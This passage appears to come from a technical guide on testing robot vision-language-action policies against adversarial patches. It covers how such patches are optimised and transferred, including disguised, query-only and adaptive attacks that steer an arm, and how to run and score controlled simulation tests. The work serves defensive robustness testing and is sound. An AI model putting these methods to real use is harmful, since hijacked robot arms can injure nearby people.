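$$J=\mathcal{L}_1+10\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{PAD}}+0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{PSM}}$$

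$\mathcal{L}_1$ is the total change in the surrogate's features, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}}$ pushes each patched image's features away from those of the clean image. The third term concerns attention:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PAD}}=d_{\text{patch}}-0.8\max(0,d_{\text{other}})-\max\big(0,\;0.1-(d_{\text{patch}}-d_{\text{top}})\big)$$

where $d_{\text{patch}}$ is the extra attention that the instruction's most influential words pay to the patch, $d_{\text{other}}$ is the extra attention they pay to the rest of the image, and $d_{\text{top}}$ is the largest increase on any single tile outside the patch. The last term, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{PSM}}$, pulls the patch's features towards common words such as "put", "open" and "left", and away from the current instruction.

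Before each round of patch updates, the method also computes a nearly invisible change to the image that weakens the patch. The patch is then optimized to work despite that change. This imitates a surrogate model with some training against attacks, because patches made on such models tend to transfer better.

Lu and colleagues support the feature terms with a bound. If the victim's features equal a linear map $A$ of the surrogate's, plus a remainder that the patch changes by at most $\varepsilon$, then

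$$\|\Delta g\|_2\;\ge\;\sigma_{\min}(A)\,\|\Delta z\|_2-\varepsilon$$

where $\Delta z$ and $\Delta g$ are the shifts in the surrogate's and the victim's features, and $\sigma_{\min}(A)$ is the factor for the direction that $A$ shrinks most. A large enough shift in the surrogate must then appear in the victim too. The catch is that $\sigma_{\min}(A)$ can be close to zero when features have thousands of dimensions, and the close match that Lu and colleagues measured holds along the best-aligned directions. So the bound gives a reason to try feature objectives, without promising that any particular patch will transfer.

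Their simulated results fit that reading. A patch made on OpenVLA cut the success rate of one OpenVLA-OFT model from 98.25% to 5.75%, while a patch made with the best of the older action objectives left it at 41.25%. The same method lowered $\pi_0$'s success rate only from 92% to 86%. Xu and colleagues' random noise lowered it by about five points, so most of that six-point drop could come from having any patch in view.

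### Attacking the first step of an action

$\pi_0$ and its successor $\pi_{0.5}$ do not choose bins. They start from a chunk of random numbers and refine it into a chunk of actions over ten steps, a method called flow matching:

$$A^{k+1}=A^{k}+\tfrac{1}{10}\,v(A^{k},o),\qquad k=0,\dots,9$$

$A^0$ is the random start, $o$ is the observation (camera images, instruction and joint positions), and $v$ is the network's output, the velocity, which gives the direction and size of each change. An earlier benchmark had found that such policies resist simple attacks that break OpenVLA. Tae and Lee (2026), in *DRIFT*, argue that this robustness was largely an illusion, produced by attacks that ignored the ten steps. Their own attack raises the change in velocity at the first step alone:

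$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DRIFT}}=\mathbb{E}\,\big\|v(A^{0},o^{+})-v(A^{0},o)\big\|^2$$

where $o^+$ is the observation with the patch. They pasted the patch over the gripper in the simulated wrist-camera image. The table shows the share of otherwise successful rollouts that each attack spoiled, averaged over the four LIBERO suites.

| Attack | $\pi_0$ | $\pi_{0.5}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 3.7% | 6.5% |
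| UADA | 13.2% | 30.5% |
| EDPA | 25.3% | 1.5% |
| DRIFT | 99.8% | 99.3% |

For $\pi_0$, the patch filled 2% of the wrist image, which Tae and Lee equate with a sticker two or three centimetres wide. EDPA had no effect at that size, so Tae and Lee gave it four times the area. For $\pi_{0.5}$, every attack used the larger area, about 8% of the image. The figures for the older attacks may be somewhat low because each attack ran for 500 updates, whereas Xu and colleagues ran EDPA for 50,000. But nothing suggests that a longer run would close a gap of this size.

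Attacking more of the steps made the patch weaker. When Tae and Lee raised the velocity change over the first three steps together, the attack spoiled 77.5% of the rollouts on $\pi_0$, and with all ten steps it spoiled 14.9% in a follow-up experiment. The patch weakens because the gradient for the first step points partly against the gradient for the last, and much of each cancels when the optimiser adds them up. A method that removes the conflicting parts before adding brought the three-step attack back to 100%, but raised the ten-step attack only to 30.9%. So an attacker who has every weight of the policy and computes the gradient through the whole computation can still end up with a poor patch.

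Tae and Lee also traced what the arm did in five rollouts. The gripper closed within the first seven control steps, long before the hand was near the bowl, and the arm then travelled about 40 centimetres on average with its gripper shut. A success rate would count these as five failures, the same as if the arm had never moved.

The plan for the picking arm relied on inspections at each shift to catch stickers on the gripper. Such a sticker would be two or three centimetres wide. Inspectors may not be able to spot it by colour either, since a grey version of the patch also reached 100%, although its pixels had to change about twice as much from the plain grey starting image.

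### Patches that look ordinary

Most optimised patches look like coloured noise, and a member of staff may remove one from a table. *Hidden in Plain Sight* presents a method, DURA, for patches that resemble ordinary pictures. It uses a diffusion model, an image generator that turns noise into a picture through many small clean-up steps. The attacker starts from a harmless picture, adds some noise in the generator's compressed representation, and lets the generator clean it up again while nudging each step towards an image that makes the robot perform a chosen action:

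$$z_{t-1}=u_{t-1}-s\,g_t$$

Here $u_{t-1}$ is the generator's own next version of the picture, $g_t$ is the direction that increases the distance between the robot's action and the target, and $s$ is the size of the nudge. The method also mixes in 20% of the harmless picture's path at every step, which keeps the result from drifting into noise.

With access to the policy's internals, $g_t$ is an ordinary gradient. Without it, the attacker makes $K$ random variants of the current picture, submits each one to the policy and compares the actions that come back:

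$$g_t=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(L_k-b)\,\frac{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}{\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}}\;\epsilon_k$$

Here $\epsilon_k$ is the random change in variant $k$, $L_k$ is how far the resulting action was from the target, $b$ is a reference level that reduces random error, and $\alpha_t$ describes how much noise the generator uses at step $t$. Variants that took the robot away from the target get a positive weight, and the update moves the picture away from those variants.

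OpenVLA failed 100% of LIBERO rollouts with white-box patches optimised on simulated images, and 86.0% with the query-only version. It failed 39.5% with an unoptimised natural picture of the same size. The query-only patch was weakest on LIBERO-Goal, where OpenVLA failed 68% of rollouts.

A failure rate cannot show whether the patch steered the robot or merely confused it. *Hidden in Plain Sight* therefore adds "attack precision", the share of action steps that match the attacker's target, averaged over rollouts. It was 82.0% for the white-box patches and 67.3% for the query-only ones, compared with 25.0% for the same policy with no patch. The comparison doesn't include a harmless control patch, which might also make the arm hesitate. When the target action is to stand still, that hesitation would count as precision. Testers who use this measure should therefore compute it for a control patch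 as well.

### Patches from a parent model

An attacker may not have access to the target policy or any other robot policy. Most VLAs are built from a public vision-language model (VLM) that has never controlled a robot. *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (Pang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a patch computed only on that VLM still works on the VLA built from it.

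They minimise two losses. One resembles EDPA's: it makes each image tile hard to recognise as its former self, and adds a term that reduces the plain similarity between the two versions. The other concerns words. For an image tile with internal state $h_i$ in a middle layer, and a word $q$ that the model represents as $w_q$, the score

$$s_i(q)=\text{norm}(h_i)^{\top}w_q$$

shows how strongly that tile carries the idea of, say, "bowl". The patch should push this score down for the words that name the target object, its features and its position. Combining the losses takes some care. When the optimiser used both from the start, OpenVLA still succeeded in 47.0% of LIBERO-Spatial rollouts. When it worked on the first loss alone until that had taken hold and then added the second, success fell to 39.0%.

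The table gives OpenVLA's average success over the four suites, with patches that cover 5% of the image at random positions.

| Patch | Relation of the model to OpenVLA | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 68.75% |
| Random noise | | 48.98% |
| Plain grey | | 48.15% |
| Computed on Prismatic-7B | Parent | 33.20% |
| Computed on LLaVA-1.5-7B | Same language backbone, different image encoder | 43.78% |
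| Computed on PaliGemma-3B | Different backbone, partly similar encoder | 48.73% |

The parent's patch lowers OpenVLA's score by about 16 points more than noise does. That is a real effect, but white-box patches have brought the same policy to zero. A patch from the wrong parent adds almost nothing, and a shared language backbone helps the attack only a little, so most of the weakness seems to lie in the image encoder. Noise alone lowered OpenVLA's score by 20 points here but by only 5 in Wang and colleagues' tests. They kept their patches clear of objects and the arm, while a patch at a random position can land on the bowl.

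The choice of control patch can also affect the result. Noise and plain grey gave almost the same result for OpenVLA, but for UniVLA, another descendant of Prismatic, noise lowered success to 67.55% and grey only to 74.35%. A tester who used only grey on UniVLA would attribute to optimisation about seven percentage points of the drop that any busy pattern could have produced. For natural-looking patches, the fair control is an unoptimised natural picture.

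### Choosing a set of patches

White-box patches test the worst case, while transferred patches test a weaker attacker, so a release report should list their results separately. To represent an attacker who owns an identical picking arm, the tester should compute white-box patches on the weights that ship. The visitor and the sender of goods have only the public parent policy, so the tester should compute their patches on that policy, using a transfer objective such as the one from Lu and colleagues.

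Relying on a single surrogate is risky, even when it seems the obvious choice. Pang and colleagues attacked $\pi_{0.5}$ with patches made on PaliGemma, the model it was built on, and its average task success never fell below 92.2%. A UADA patch made on OpenVLA, from another model family, lowered it to 87.7%. Real attackers can try several public models and keep the patches that work, and testers should do the same.

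No objective is best for every policy. EDPA did slightly better than UADA on OpenVLA in Xu and colleagues' tests, but much worse on $\pi_{0.5}$ in Tae and Lee's. Every white-box test should include at least one action objective and one feature objective. If the policy builds its actions in steps, the test should also attack those steps. Where someone could get hurt, it should also include several target actions, such as moving left, moving right and pressing down.

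Testers also need to run the optimiser from more than one random start. UADA's result for $\pi_{0.5}$ on LIBERO-Spatial was 34.7%, with a standard deviation of 46.2 points over three starts. With results limited to between 0 and 100, a spread that large means one start spoiled nearly everything and the other two almost nothing. If a third of starts succeed, a tester who runs the attack once will miss the weakness two times in three. With five starts the chance of missing it is about 13%, and with ten it is under 2%. An attacker needs only one good patch, so the result for the strongest patch matters, and the average over starts can be misleading.

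Suppose the tester of the picking arm makes 25 patches, using two untargeted objectives and three target movements with five starts each. Twenty short rollouts per patch would be enough to discard the weak ones, and the strongest few can then go on to the full test. That test needs fresh rollouts, because the best of the 25 will have scored well partly by luck.

Pang and colleagues' results suggest that ranking patches by how much they change the policy's output on single images is unreliable, although it saves time. On LIBERO-Spatial, the similarity scores between patched and clean actions were close, at 0.48 for their patch and 0.52 for noise, but the success rates were 39.0% with the patch and 66.2% with noise.

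### Attacking the system that will ship

A patch made for the bare model may fail against the product for reasons an attacker could easily get around. If the product compresses its camera images, filters them or raises an alarm at strange ones, the attacker can include all of that in the optimisation. Such an attack is called adaptive, and its general form is

$$\max_{\delta}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[J\big(\pi(G(P))\big)-\lambda\,D(P)\Big]$$

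where $P$ is the camera image with the patch $\delta$ in it, $G$ is whatever the defence does to the image, $D$ is the detector's alarm score and $\lambda$ sets how much the attacker cares about staying unnoticed. If $G$ involves chance, the average has to cover that as well. Some defences contain steps such as rounding, which have no useful gradient. The tester can substitute a smooth approximation while computing the patch, then measure the result on the real defence.

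Tae and Lee tried this with JPEG compression, which discards fine detail. At a medium quality setting, the ordinary DRIFT patch spoiled only 2% of $\pi_0$'s rollouts, but a patch optimised with the compression included spoiled 28.7%. The compression still helped a good deal, though a tester who had stopped at the first result would have greatly overrated it. The 28.7% comes from one adaptive attack, and a better one might do more damage.

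The same reasoning applies to safeguards that come after the policy. UADA optimizes for the largest possible movements, so if the controller caps the hand's speed, the cap will limit those movements and the result may look reassuring. An attacker who knows about the cap would aim for a steady push just below it, so the tester also needs a patch that produces that motion.

### Signs of a weak attack

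A weak attack can make a policy look robust, as happened with $\pi_{0.5}$. Pang and colleagues' combined patch left it at 93.6% success, against 94.6% with noise. They called the policy "fundamentally hard to attack through visual-patch transfer" and partly credited its step-by-step action process, which they thought smooths disturbances away. DRIFT then spoiled 99.3% of the policy's rollouts by attacking that process, which contradicts the idea that the design protects it. The two tests differed in more than their objectives, because DRIFT also had white-box access and a fixed patch position over the gripper. The narrower claim about transfer still holds, since DRIFT patches made on $\pi_0$ spoiled at most 8.9% of $\pi_{0.5}$'s rollouts.

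Several simple checks could have raised doubts earlier. The first is to compare the optimised patch with an unoptimised control patch. In Tae and Lee's tests, EDPA did less harm to $\pi_{0.5}$ than random noise did, which means the optimisation had achieved nothing useful. The query-only baseline in *Hidden in Plain Sight* has a similar problem. It made OpenVLA fail 42.3% of the time, less than three percentage points more often than an unoptimised picture did, and the failure rate stayed between about 40% and 48% as the query budget varied sixteenfold.

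An attack with more access to the policy should also do at least as well as one with less. On $\pi_0$-FAST, the white-box attack TMA caused a 58.0% failure rate, while DURA reached 100% using only queries. The lower rate therefore reflects a poor search, and a tester who had only that figure would have overestimated the policy's robustness.

Failure rates can also jump when the patch gets slightly larger or its colours are allowed to change slightly more. DURA's white-box patches had a modest effect when they covered 1% of the image, but caused 77% failures at 2% and 99% at 5%. Tae and Lee found a similar jump with DRIFT when they limited how far each colour value could move from a starting image, on a scale from 0 to 1. The attack spoiled at most 8.2% of rollouts at a limit of 0.05, but it spoiled 97% at 0.1. Because a test at a single size can miss such a jump, testers should keep enlarging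 the patch until the robot fails, even past any size a real attacker would use, and report the size at which failures jump. If the robot still works when the patch fills the camera's whole view, the patch is probably not reaching the policy.

If the optimiser's score is still improving when the run ends, the run was too short. A better score also doesn't always mean a more disruptive patch. One of Pang and colleagues' variants suppressed the target words more thoroughly than their final method but disrupted the robot less.

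Before any of this, the tester can run the full procedure on the original OpenVLA. UADA, EDPA and DURA all raise its failure rate to 100%, or very close, in the simulator. A test set-up that reaches only 60% there has a fault and will underestimate how vulnerable a new robot is to patches.

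## Running and scoring tests in simulation

Before adding a patch to the simulation, the tester runs the policy on the benchmark as the policy's makers did and compares the success rate with the published one. If the gap is larger than chance explains, the set-up has a fault, and the tester may later blame the patch for failures the fault caused.

Wu and colleagues describe two mistakes that are easy to make when running OpenVLA-OFT. The first is installing the standard build of a software library instead of the modified build the policy needs. Both builds have the same version number, so checking it would not reveal the error. The second is failing to crop the camera image to its centre, which the released policies also need. The group attacked the policy only after its results without an attack matched the published ones.

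The same simulated rollout can unfold differently on different computers. In *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran the same OpenVLA-OFT rollouts on two computers with the same type of graphics card but different processors. The simulated states diverged in all ten tasks, and in five of them the difference reached the camera images and the actions. In one task, a tiny difference at the first step reached the images at step 54, the actions at step 58 and the success check at step 88. Repeated runs on one machine were identical. A tester should therefore run every condition on the same hardware and save the software versions, the settings and the outcome of each rollout.

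### Matching the episodes

Next, the tester fixes the tasks, starting states, random seeds and time limit. LIBERO comes with saved starting states for each task. Liu and colleagues use the first ten for each of its 40 tasks, giving 400 rollouts per policy and condition. Without a patch, the choice of starting states seems to matter little. When Jiang and colleagues drew new ones and ran 10,000 rollouts for each of three policies, success rates changed by less than one percentage point.

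Each starting state needs one rollout without a patch, one with a control patch and one with the adversarial patch, so that a bowl in an awkward position makes the task harder in all three conditions. Policies such as $\pi_0$ generate each action starting from random numbers, which should be the same in each condition. The time limit also has to stay the same, because a patch that only slows the robot down causes failures under a short limit but not under a long one.

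### Putting the patch in the scene

The quickest method is to paste the patch onto the camera image, as Wang and colleagues and Pang and colleagues both did. A pasted patch always faces the camera and never shrinks with distance. It also covers the gripper when the two overlap in the image, whereas the gripper would hide a paper patch lying on a table.

Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, tested how well simulated patches predict the effect of printed ones on image classifiers and detectors. They reconstructed real scenes in three dimensions, added the patch to the reconstruction and compared the results with photographs of the printed patch. The attack's success rate agreed with the photographs at 99.30% for the reconstructed scenes and 93.54% for pasted patches. Pasting did much worse than its average in close, slanted views, where it could predict a high success rate for a printed patch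 that almost never worked. A wrist camera often has this kind of view of a table. Yuan and Zhang did not test robot policies, so the size of the error for them is unknown.

Liu and colleagues' method, OAPA (object-associated patch attack), treats the patch as a 25-centimetre square in the room. During optimisation, two formulas determine where it appears in each camera's image:

$$x_{v,i}=\text{proj}\big(P_v(s)\,T\,\bar u_i\big),\qquad M_v(x)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } z_{\text{patch}}(x)\le z_{\text{scene}}(x)+\epsilon\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

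Here $\bar u_i$ is a corner of the square, $T$ moves it to its place in the room, and $P_v(s)$ describes camera $v$ when the scene is in state $s$. The function proj divides by distance, so far corners move closer together in the image. The second formula compares distances from the camera at each pixel $x$, with a small tolerance $\epsilon$, and marks the patch as visible ($M_v=1$) only where nothing stands in front of it.

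For the test rollouts, Liu and colleagues replace these formulas with the simulator's own graphics. They add the patch as a flat square that the cameras can see but the robot cannot touch, and that stays fixed throughout the rollout. The control patch is the same square with random colours. They place each patch under the first movable object that the instruction names, using that object's position in a reference starting state.

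The group optimised its patches on the FastWAM policy, using only the LIBERO-Long tasks, to change the internal numbers that the policy uses to produce its actions. The RMS patch maximises the total size of that change, while the cosine patch maximises only the change in direction. The group then tested both patches on four other policies without further optimisation.

### Working out the adversarial excess

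Wu and colleagues use the term adversarial excess for the part of the damage that a control does not reproduce. With a control patch, it is

$$E=S_{\text{control}}-S_{\text{adversarial}}$$

where $S$ is a success rate and the result is in percentage points. The table applies it to OAPA's cosine patch, averaged over the four suites.

| Policy | No patch | Random patch | Optimised patch | Lost with random patch | Adversarial excess |
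|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM | 95.5% | 62.25% | 32.5% | 33.25 | 29.75 |
| LaWAM | 99.0% | 92.25% | 36.75% | 6.75 | 55.5 |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.5% | 86.0% | 38.75% | 12.5 | 47.25 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.25% | 87.5% | 50.0% | 8.75 | 37.5 |
| $\pi_0$ | 93.0% | 76.25% | 26.0% | 16.75 | 50.25 |

FastWAM loses 63 points with the optimised patch and 33.25 points, or 53% as much, with a patch of random colours. OpenVLA-OFT loses 46.25 points with the optimised patch, and the random patch accounts for only 19% of that loss. FastWAM is therefore weaker by total loss, but OpenVLA-OFT is weaker by adversarial excess, the loss beyond what the random patch causes.

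The success rate under the control patch limits this excess, though, because an optimised patch can only remove the successes that remain. That rate was 62.25% for FastWAM and 87.5% for OpenVLA-OFT. Optimisation removed 48% of the remaining successes for FastWAM and 43% for OpenVLA-OFT, so FastWAM's smaller excess does not show that it resists optimised patterns better.

The average also hides large differences between suites. On LIBERO-Spatial, FastWAM succeeded in 55% of rollouts with the random patch and 58% with the RMS patch, so optimisation did not make the patch more effective. On LIBERO-Object, it succeeded in 69% with the random patch, 10% with the RMS patch and 8% with the cosine patch. A test report should give the excess over the random patch for each suite, and ideally for each task.

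It should also give the total loss, since people near the robot are no safer when a random pattern causes the failure. FastWAM's result with random colours suggests that an ordinary place mat might disrupt it. Training on more cluttered tables could help with that, while a much larger loss from an optimised patch than from a random one would suggest adding a defence against optimised patterns.

### Choosing the control

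Testers cannot reuse another study's random-patch control result, even for the same policy and benchmark, because the patches can differ in size, position and random content. OpenVLA's performance fell far more with Pang and colleagues' random patches than with Wang and colleagues'. *VLAGuard* (2026) reports a failure rate for OpenVLA of 49.5% with a random patch and 23.2% with none.

An unoptimised picture can lower task success more than an optimised patch. In *Detect and Suppress*, Horiba, Aoki and colleagues (2026) tested a one-camera version of $\pi_{0.5}$ that completed 54.4% of LIBERO-Long tasks without a patch. An optimised patch lowered this to 46.8% when it appeared three times during each rollout and to 26.0% when it appeared ten times. A plain picture of a gripper lowered it to 30.4% and 4.4%, respectively.

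The adversarial excess over the gripper picture is about −16 and −22 points. A negative excess means the optimiser failed to find a stronger pattern that anyone with a printer could make. Testers should include several controls, such as random colours, an ordinary picture and a picture of the robot's own gripper, and report the excess over each.

### Moving the patch

Liu and colleagues also moved their patches to three spots on the table chosen without regard to the objects. FastWAM's success rate with the cosine patch rose from 32.5% to between 73.25% and 85.75%, and OpenVLA-OFT's rose from 50% to between 78% and 87%. For FastWAM, an optimised patch elsewhere on the table did less harm than a square of random colours under the object. Liu and colleagues report no results for a random patch at the three new spots, so readers can't calculate how much more harm the optimised patch did there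 than a random one would have.

In another test, they used six LIBERO-Long tasks in which the robot has to handle two movable objects, and put the patch under the second one. Across five policies, only 7 of 300 rollouts succeeded with the cosine patch. In 265 of the 293 failures, the robot handled the first object correctly. An attacker may therefore be able to choose which object the robot mishandles by placing the patch under it. This comparison included four older attacks but no random patch, so part of the effect may come from clutter under the second object.

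For the picking arm, a tester should put the sheet under the item to be picked, beside it, and at the edge of the bin, with a control patch in each place. Recording each stage of the task separately would show whether the arm failed to grasp the item or dropped it on the way.

### Removing the patch partway

A success rate cannot separate the errors a robot makes while it sees a patch from the lasting damage those errors do. Wu and colleagues isolate the lasting damage in a recovery experiment that uses OpenVLA-OFT as the policy and EDPA as the attack.

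They first found the moment when the patch began to matter. After each chunk of eight actions, they ran the policy on the same simulated state with and without the patch and measured

$$d_t=\tfrac{1}{D}\,\big\|\pi(o_t^{+})-\pi(o_t)\big\|_1$$

which is the average difference between the two predicted actions, over the $D$ numbers that describe them. Here $o_t^{+}$ is the observation with the patch and $o_t$ the one without. The onset is the first of two consecutive checks at which $d_t$ exceeds 95% of the values that a random patch produces.

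They then compared the optimised patch with three controls. The first was a random patch of the same size in the same place. The other two used no patch and added errors directly to the robot's actions, of the same size as those under the optimised patch. The "deviation-matched" errors took a new random direction at every chunk, and the "fixed-direction" errors kept one random direction for the whole episode. Finally, they removed the disturbance, restored the saved state and let the policy continue with clean images and the same number of remaining steps.

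Restoring a saved state exactly turned out to be difficult. LIBERO's standard snapshot omits three things:

- the internal command of the gripper's controller
- the camera and joint readings from the moment of saving
- some of the variables that determine where fixtures stand and how they look

A rollout resumed from a saved simulation state can differ from the original if the state leaves out information. One omission could change the next action by 0.148, about 20 of OpenVLA's bins, and another changed some pixels by up to 198 on a scale of 255. Either fault could look like lasting damage from a patch. Wu and colleagues saved the missing information, then checked the saved states by replaying rollouts from them with nothing changed. They used only states from which the replay produced exactly the same actions, ended at the same step and had the same outcome.

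The table gives the share of LIBERO-Long tasks that the policy still finished after each disturbance ended.

| Time after onset | Optimised patch | Fixed-direction errors | Deviation-matched errors | Random patch | Episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 77.9% | 92.2% | 97.4% | 94.8% | 77 |
| 0.4 s (1 chunk) | 70.7% | 96.0% | 97.3% | 93.3% | 75 |
| 0.8 s (2 chunks) | 64.9% | 94.6% | 93.2% | 94.6% | 74 |
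| 2 s (5 chunks) | 36.2% | 87.0% | 89.9% | 95.7% | 69 |

The policy finished all of these episodes when undisturbed, so the failures were not due to a lack of remaining steps. After two seconds, the failure rate was 50.7 percentage points higher than with fixed-direction errors, and it was higher in all ten tasks. On LIBERO-Goal, the policy finished 39.3% of episodes after the optimised patch and 85.4% to 93.3% after the controls.

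The patch tended to push the arm the same way from one chunk to the next. On LIBERO-Long, successive errors had a cosine similarity of 0.813, compared with 0.370 for the random patch. But the policy recovered from 87% of errors that always pushed in one fixed direction, so the damage must depend on which way the errors push the arm in a given scene. Wu and colleagues do not know what makes some directions so harmful.

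The original OpenVLA showed a similar effect, finishing 3.0% of tasks after two seconds with the optimised patch and 42.4% after the random one. It is closely related to OpenVLA-OFT, and both experiments used one kind of attack with patches pasted onto the image, so it is unclear how far the result extends to other policies and to printed patches.

### Intervening early or late

If damage builds up this quickly, the speed of a defence should matter. Wu and colleagues tested this with a recovery adapter, a small set of extra weights trained on states produced by the attack. They kept only states from which the policy failed with the patch in view but succeeded without it, which left 151 of 303 candidates on LIBERO-Long. They trained the adapter to output, given the patched image, the action that the original policy would output given the clean one.

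In the test, they switched the adapter on 0.4 or 2 seconds after onset, used patches it had not been trained on, and left the patch in view.

| Suite | No adapter | Adapter on after 0.4 s | Adapter on after 2 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Long | 7.7% | 47.4% | 20.5% |
| LIBERO-Goal | 21.4% | 88.1% | 39.3% |

Ordinary training on patched images of normal demonstrations did about as well, with 48.7% and 21.8% on LIBERO-Long. The delay affected the score far more than the choice between the two training methods. Each run on LIBERO-Long had only 26 eligible episodes, so one episode changes the score by almost four points, but the delay caused a much larger drop.

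The experimenters chose when to switch the adapter on. A real product would need a detector, which takes time and makes mistakes. Test results for a defence should therefore include the time from onset to intervention. Even a perfect patch remover would act too late for most LIBERO-Long episodes if it took two seconds.

### Measuring errors and harm

Task failure is easy to score because the simulator checks the goal automatically. But it treats a dropped cup, a frozen arm and a violent swing as the same result. Wang and colleagues' action discrepancy, or NAD (for normalised action discrepancy), distinguishes small errors from large ones:

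$$\text{NAD}=\frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{i\in I}\frac{|\hat a_i-a_i|}{\max\big(a_i-a_i^{\min},\;a_i^{\max}-a_i\big)}$$

where $I$ is the set of numbers under attack, $\hat a_i$ is the action with the patch, $a_i$ is the correct action, and $a_i^{\min}$ and $a_i^{\max}$ are the ends of its range.

NAD requires a known correct action, which recorded demonstrations supply. Once the patch has moved the arm somewhere no demonstration covers, the correct action is unknown. Wu and colleagues' $d_t$ instead compares the policy with itself, so a tester can compute it at any point in a simulated rollout.

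A higher NAD does not always go with more failures. When Wang and colleagues made UPA patches on LIBERO data, the patches had an NAD of 14.5% and caused a failure rate of 89.7%. Patches made with the same objective on recordings of real robots had an NAD of 26.9% and caused a failure rate of 70.7% in LIBERO. This is partly because the group measured the two NADs on different recordings.

Neither measure records whether the arm hit something. *FreezeVLA* (2025) describes an attack that makes a robot stop responding to instructions. The robot would fail every task, but its arm would be dangerous only if it stopped while pressing on something or holding a load over someone.

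Conversely, robots often complete a task but move dangerously along the way, even without an attack. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adds safety rules to existing simulated tasks. A rollout breaks a rule if, for example, a contact force exceeds 200 newtons, the robot moves a bystander object more than 5 millimetres, it tilts a carried object more than 15 degrees, or the arm touches itself. Tasks that require an action, such as tilting a bottle into a rack, are exempt from the rule against it.

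Fifteen policies completed more than 90% of LIBERO tasks, yet each broke at least one safety rule in 18% to 28% of rollouts. Across 18,000 rollouts in two benchmarks, 58% of failures and 22% of successes broke a rule. Successes still made up roughly two thirds of the unsafe rollouts because they far outnumbered failures. A tester who used task failure to identify unsafe rollouts would have missed most of them and flagged many harmless ones.

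These policies were tested without patches, so the figures are a baseline. To measure harm, a patch test needs to compare the share of rollouts that break a rule with the adversarial patch to the share with the control patch, and subtract the second from the first, as it does for success. On one LIBERO-Goal task, at least 89.5% of every policy's successful rollouts broke a rule even without a patch, so a high rate on that task is little evidence that a patch caused harm.

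It also helps to record how badly a rollout broke the rule. For contact force, Fan and colleagues use

$$v=\min\!\left(1,\;\frac{\max(0,\,F-200)}{200}\right)$$

where $F$ is the peak force in newtons. A contact of 201 newtons scores almost 0, one of 300 scores 0.5 and anything from 400 upwards scores 1. In LIBERO, half of the rollouts that broke a force limit never exceeded it for more than one control step at a time, so recording only every tenth step would miss many of them. The simulator also smooths short impacts. Its forces are more useful for comparing one patch with another than for predicting an injury.

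LIBERO has no people in it, but a tester can mark out where someone would stand. For the picking arm, this could be a box along the side of the table. The simulator would record whether any part of the arm enters the box, how far it goes in and how fast it is moving. Speed is the distance between consecutive recorded positions multiplied by the number of steps per second, so moving 5 centimetres in one step at 20 steps per second is a speed of 1 metre per second. This test should use patches optimised to move the arm into the box.

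| Measure | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Task failure | Loss of useful work | Dangerous successes, harmless failures |
| NAD or $d_t$ | Size of wrong commands | Whether the arm was near anything |
| Peak contact force | Hard impacts | Near misses |
| Speed | Fast movements | Slow crushing |
| Entry into forbidden space | Reaching towards people | Thrown or dropped objects |

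### How many rollouts

A success rate from a limited number of rollouts is only an estimate. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) gives an example in which one policy succeeded in 15 of 18 attempts (83.3%) and another in 11 of 17 (64.7%). There was still an 11% chance that the second policy was really better.

A confidence interval makes this uncertainty visible. For $k$ successes in $n$ rollouts, with $p=k/n$ and $z=1.96$, the 95% Wilson interval is

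$$\frac{p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

FastWAM's 32.5% over 400 rollouts has an interval of 28% to 37%. The excess is a difference between two rates, so its interval is wider. The Newcombe method, which combines two Wilson intervals, gives an interval of 23 to 36 points for FastWAM's excess of 29.75 points and 31 to 43 points for OpenVLA-OFT's excess of 37.5 points. Optimisation clearly damaged both policies, but the data are not enough to tell which has the larger excess.

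The same check weakens one of Liu and colleagues' smaller claims, that their cosine patch beats DRIFT, the strongest older attack, against OpenVLA-OFT. The policy's success rate was 50% under the cosine patch and 55.25% under DRIFT. The interval for that difference runs from about −2 to 12 points, so the two attacks may be equally strong against this policy.

Matched episodes allow a sharper comparison. Let $b$ be the number of starting states from which the robot succeeds only with the control patch, and $c$ the number from which it succeeds only with the adversarial patch. The excess is $(b-c)/n$. If the two patches were equally harmful, $b$ and $c$ would differ only by chance, and the exact McNemar test gives the probability of a gap at least this large:

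$$2\sum_{k=0}^{c}\binom{b+c}{k}\,2^{-(b+c)}\qquad (b>c)$$

*Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) works through a comparison of two policies in which 19 episode outcomes changed in one direction and 8 in the other. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur 5.2% of the time, just above the usual 5% limit for statistical significance. The calculation needs the outcome of every episode, which few papers publish. Jiang and colleagues found that the published averages were enough to prove statistical significance for only 19.8% of claims to a new LIBERO record.

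The tester should choose the number of rollouts based on the smallest difference in success rate worth detecting. *Physical AI* (2026) calculates that telling a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 independent trials per policy, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. By the same formula, telling 80% from 90% takes about 199 trials per policy, and telling 85% from 90% takes about 686.

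Those trials have to be independent. If the policy and the simulator are deterministic, running one starting state thirty times gives the same result thirty times. The self-improvement study ran each of 2,000 starting scenes three times and counted the runs as 2,000 cases, not 6,000. Rollouts of the same task also tend to succeed or fail together. When the study resampled whole tasks instead of scenes, one interval widened from 0.12–0.82 to 0.07–0.98 points.

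A tester who stops as soon as the result looks good will also get an interval that is too narrow. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) recommends that testers who want to stop early use a sequential test with an interval designed for that purpose.

### When nothing goes wrong

Suppose the picking arm never enters the forbidden box during the test. If the true chance of entry is $q$ per rollout, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent rollouts is $(1-q)^n$. To claim with 95% confidence that $q$ is below 1%, the tester needs

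$$0.99^{\,n}\le 0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99}\approx 298.1$$

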